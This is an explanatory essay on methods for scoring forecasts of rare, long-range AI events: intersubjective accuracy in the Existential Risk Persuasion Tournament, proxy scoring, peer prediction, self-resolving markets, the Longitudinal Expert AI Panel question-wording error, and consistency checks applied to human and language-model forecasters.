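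### Predicting others in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for all questions about years after 2030. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The organisers call success at this second task intersubjective accuracy. Because the two answers are separate, participants can state an unusual view without losing points, but the score does not directly reward an honest forecast of the risk itself.

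The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave much lower probabilities of extinction. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, reports that the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the bottom fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Hadshar reports a similar pattern for extinction caused by AI, which the top fifth of superforecasters put at 0.088% and superforecasters overall put at 0.38%. For AI experts, the figures were 0.24% and 3%, but the top fifth was only five people.

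Clancy takes this as a reason to trust the lower estimates. People who can predict their opponents' answers probably understand the arguments behind them, so if they still think the risk is low, they have presumably considered the case for a higher one. Partly for this reason, Clancy gives the superforecasters about a 3 in 4 chance of being closer to the truth than the experts.

Hadshar suggests another explanation. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other, and they outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. Knowing a group's opinions helps on this test but helps little in forecasting extinction. This familiarity explains the gap between the two groups better than the gap within each group, though the best-connected members of each may also have held its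 more typical views.

People may also assume that others think as they do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives median estimates of extinction risk by 2100 of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Suppose each person's guess of the superforecasters' median falls halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between the true 1% and their own estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 30% would then guess 5.5%, and someone who puts it at 0.03% would guess 0.17%. Both estimates differ from the median by a factor of about thirty, but the first guess is wrong by 4.5 percentage points and the second by only 0.8. A score based on percentage-point error would therefore favour people with low estimates, whether or not the risk is low.

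*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. They also made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when outcomes are too far away for them to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. If so, a low intersubjective score reflects a weakness in a forecaster's reasoning, but that forecaster's estimate could still be closer to the truth than the median.

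General pessimism may also contribute. Clancy reports that the third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Clancy thinks pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, while forecasting tournaments correct superforecasters who are too optimistic. But those tournaments mostly cover events that happen often enough to score, so they may not correct optimism about catastrophes.

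On questions that resolve, predicting other forecasters' answers seems to be a good sign of skill. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that intersubjective scores are almost as effective at evaluating forecasters as scores based on outcomes. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) list such scores among five kinds of measure for finding skilled forecasters when time or money is short. But as Hadshar notes, nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts of the distant future. The tournament's questions for 2030 and 2050 will test it. That should help with slow changes but may not help with a jump.

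### Proxy scoring

Proxy scoring uses an estimate of the truth, such as the average forecast of a crowd, in place of the outcome. If r is the crowd's probability, a forecaster who states p receives

r × S(p, 1) + (1 − r) × S(p, 0)

where S is a proper score. This is the expected score under a true probability of r, so it is highest at p = r. Forecasters who don't know r do best by stating their expectation of it. They are therefore honest only if they expect the crowd's average to equal their own belief, which means that any difference between the crowd and the truth must look like random error to them.

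Proxy scoring removes the luck in a single outcome by scoring forecasts against a crowd's forecast instead. Telling forecasts of 2% and 0.5% apart under the Brier score took about 2,150 windows using outcomes alone, but proxy scoring ranks them immediately. The Brier ranking is correct whenever the crowd's forecast and the true probability are on the same side of the midpoint between the two forecasts. For forecasts of 0.1% and 20%, the midpoint is 10.05%. If the crowd says 2%, proxy scoring favours the 0.1% forecaster, which is correct if the true probability is 5% but wrong if it is 15%. Asking the same crowd again would not correct that error.

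Lehmann reports that in one encouraging test, by Atanasov and colleagues (2025), proxy scoring improved forecasts of low-probability events compared with offering no reward, and did about as well as the Brier score.

### Peer prediction and self-resolving markets

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, rewards people for reports that help predict someone else's report. It assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and then receives a separate, imperfect signal of the truth. In the original version, the organiser must also know those starting beliefs and how reliable the signals are.

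Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI company is close to a jump. An inspector sees a warning sign 80% of the time if the company is close and 10% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, an inspector who has seen a warning should give a 43% chance that another inspector will report one, and an inspector who has seen none should give a 12% chance. The organiser asks each inspector only whether they saw a warning, converts the answer into a forecast of 43% or 12%, and scores that forecast against another inspector's report. If the others answer honestly, an inspector gets the highest expected score by also answering honestly.

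The inspectors can score even higher by agreeing to always report "no warning". Under the log score, they then get −0.12 every time, while honest inspectors average −0.42. As warnings become rarer, it gets easier to match other people's reports by never reporting a warning.

Participants in a simple online game by Gao and colleagues (2014) quickly found such strategies, and people paid a flat amount were more truthful. Lehmann notes that cheating was unusually easy in the game and honesty took no effort. *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* tested whether such rewards keep forecasters engaged while they wait for outcomes. Lehmann finds its evidence unconvincing because every group's forecasts were worse than random guessing. After reviewing more than 25 methods for questions without a verifiable answer, Lehmann does not yet recommend using them in science, policy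 or business.

Self-resolving prediction markets score people against a later forecast instead of the outcome. In Srinivasan, Karger and Chen's 2023 design, people forecast one after another, each seeing the earlier forecasts. After each forecast the market may close at random, and the organiser then scores all but the last few people against the final forecast. This is meant to work because a later forecaster knows everything the earlier ones revealed, plus something new. The design requires that people share the same starting beliefs and that their private clues are independent given the true outcome. If everyone relies on the same misleading benchmark, each new forecast repeats its error, and the repetition counts as confirmation.

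### When everyone makes the same mistake

The main objection to all these methods is that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal, which it went on to win. Suppose one forecaster had also said 2.3% and another 30%. Scored by minus the squared distance from the superforecasters' figure, the first would have received a perfect 0 and the second −0.077. Scored on the actual outcome, the second would have done better, with a Brier score of −0.49 compared with −0.95 for the first. Scoring against the experts' forecast of 8.6% would also have wrongly ranked the first forecaster higher, because both groups' forecasts were too low.

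These scores also penalize forecasters for correcting a shared mistake. A forecaster who knows that others always underestimate AI progress gets a better score by making the same underestimate. Scoring against outcomes would eventually favor the correction, but adding more questions scored against the same group would not.

Defenders reply, as *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for all of them to choose. Karger and colleagues add that superforecasters were well calibrated on a broad range of questions in earlier tournaments, so a forecaster has little reason to expect superforecasters to be biased.

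This reply works well when careful people can find the answer, as with next month's oil price. For a first AI jump, they may agree on a familiar number, such as a historical base rate or one that assumes little will change. The superforecasters' earlier calibration is also weaker evidence of their accuracy on AI, where they have since made large errors in the same direction.

The tournament asked each participant for their own forecast and a prediction of the others' forecasts, so an evaluator can use intersubjective accuracy without rewarding conformity. Suppose a forecaster gives a jump a 20% chance and correctly predicts that the others' median will be 2%. That forecaster knows the common view and rejects it. Someone who says 20% and expects everyone else to say 20% may not have heard the opposing arguments. The evaluator has more reason to read the first forecaster's explanation, but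 still can't tell whether 20% is right.

### A forecast of opinions reported as a probability

Questions about other people's views are also easy to misread. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members what percentage of panelists would, in December 2030, choose each of three scenarios for AI progress (slow, moderate and rapid) as the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and the Forecasting Research Institute's report initially described this as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

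*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) explains why the two differ. Two people who are 51% and 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario would both answer 30%, so the answer is not a probability.

An expert's forecast of the panel's answers can be far from the expert's own probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 15% would choose it otherwise. Under a squared-error score, the expert's best answer is the expected share of the panel choosing "rapid", which is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%, or 21.5%. A reader who took this for the probability of rapid progress would more than double the expert's estimate. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% would mean the expert gives rapid progress about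 a 12% chance.

The institute corrected its report in November 2025. It had asked about the panel's future opinion because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. That is a good reason for the wording, but the question was more than three pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. Some of the answers may therefore be probabilities, which even the corrected description would not fit. The problem affected one of 18 questions, and asking for both the probability and the expected vote would have avoided it.

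### Consistency checks

Consistency checks use only the forecaster's own probabilities. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and a later deadline can't make an event less likely. A forecaster who gives a jump a 0.1% chance in each of the next ten years can't consistently give it a 10% chance over the decade, because the chance over the decade can't exceed the sum of the yearly chances, which is 1%.

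Contradictory probabilities guarantee a worse score than a consistent set could get, whether or not a jump occurs. For example, if a forecaster gives a jump a 20% chance and no jump a 90% chance, lowering both by 5 percentage points makes them add up to 100% and improves the score in either case.

| Forecasts | Total Brier score if there is a jump | Total Brier score if there is none |
|---|---|---|
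| 20% and 90% | −1.450 | −0.050 |
| 15% and 85% | −1.445 | −0.045 |

The corrected forecasts score 0.005 better in either case, so an evaluator can deduct this amount without waiting for the outcome. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that, under the Brier score, every contradictory set of probabilities has a consistent replacement that scores better whatever happens.

Researchers have used consistency checks on language models, which can answer thousands of related questions. Fluri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models With Consistency Checks*, found that GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sports record would get worse, which is impossible. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measured contradictions by how much someone could profit from betting against them. Models with fewer contradictions tended to have better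 Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

This correlation may come from general ability, since more capable models are probably better at both logic and forecasting. Making a model more consistent therefore might not make it more accurate. The most consistent model also might not be the best at forecasting rare events, since a model that gives every possible jump a 0% chance is perfectly consistent.

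The Brier score also penalizes contradictions about rare events very little. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will double the speed of AI research this year, and a 5% chance of a jump if it does. Together these imply at least a 0.5% chance of a jump. If the same forecaster gives a jump only a 0.1% chance overall, the two figures differ by a factor of five, but the guaranteed loss on the forecasts of 0.5% and 0.1% is only 0.000008. To detect such contradictions, an evaluator should use the ratio of the two probabilities.

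The wording of a question can produce much larger differences. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement highlights its finding that members of the public estimated extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants. Asking each forecaster the same question in both formats, some time apart, would show whose small probabilities are stable enough to be worth ranking.

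Consistency checks can't show which of two consistent forecasters is right. In the earlier precursor example, the low forecaster gives a jump a 0.1% probability and the high forecaster gives it 20%, yet both would get perfect scores because each one's forecasts are consistent.
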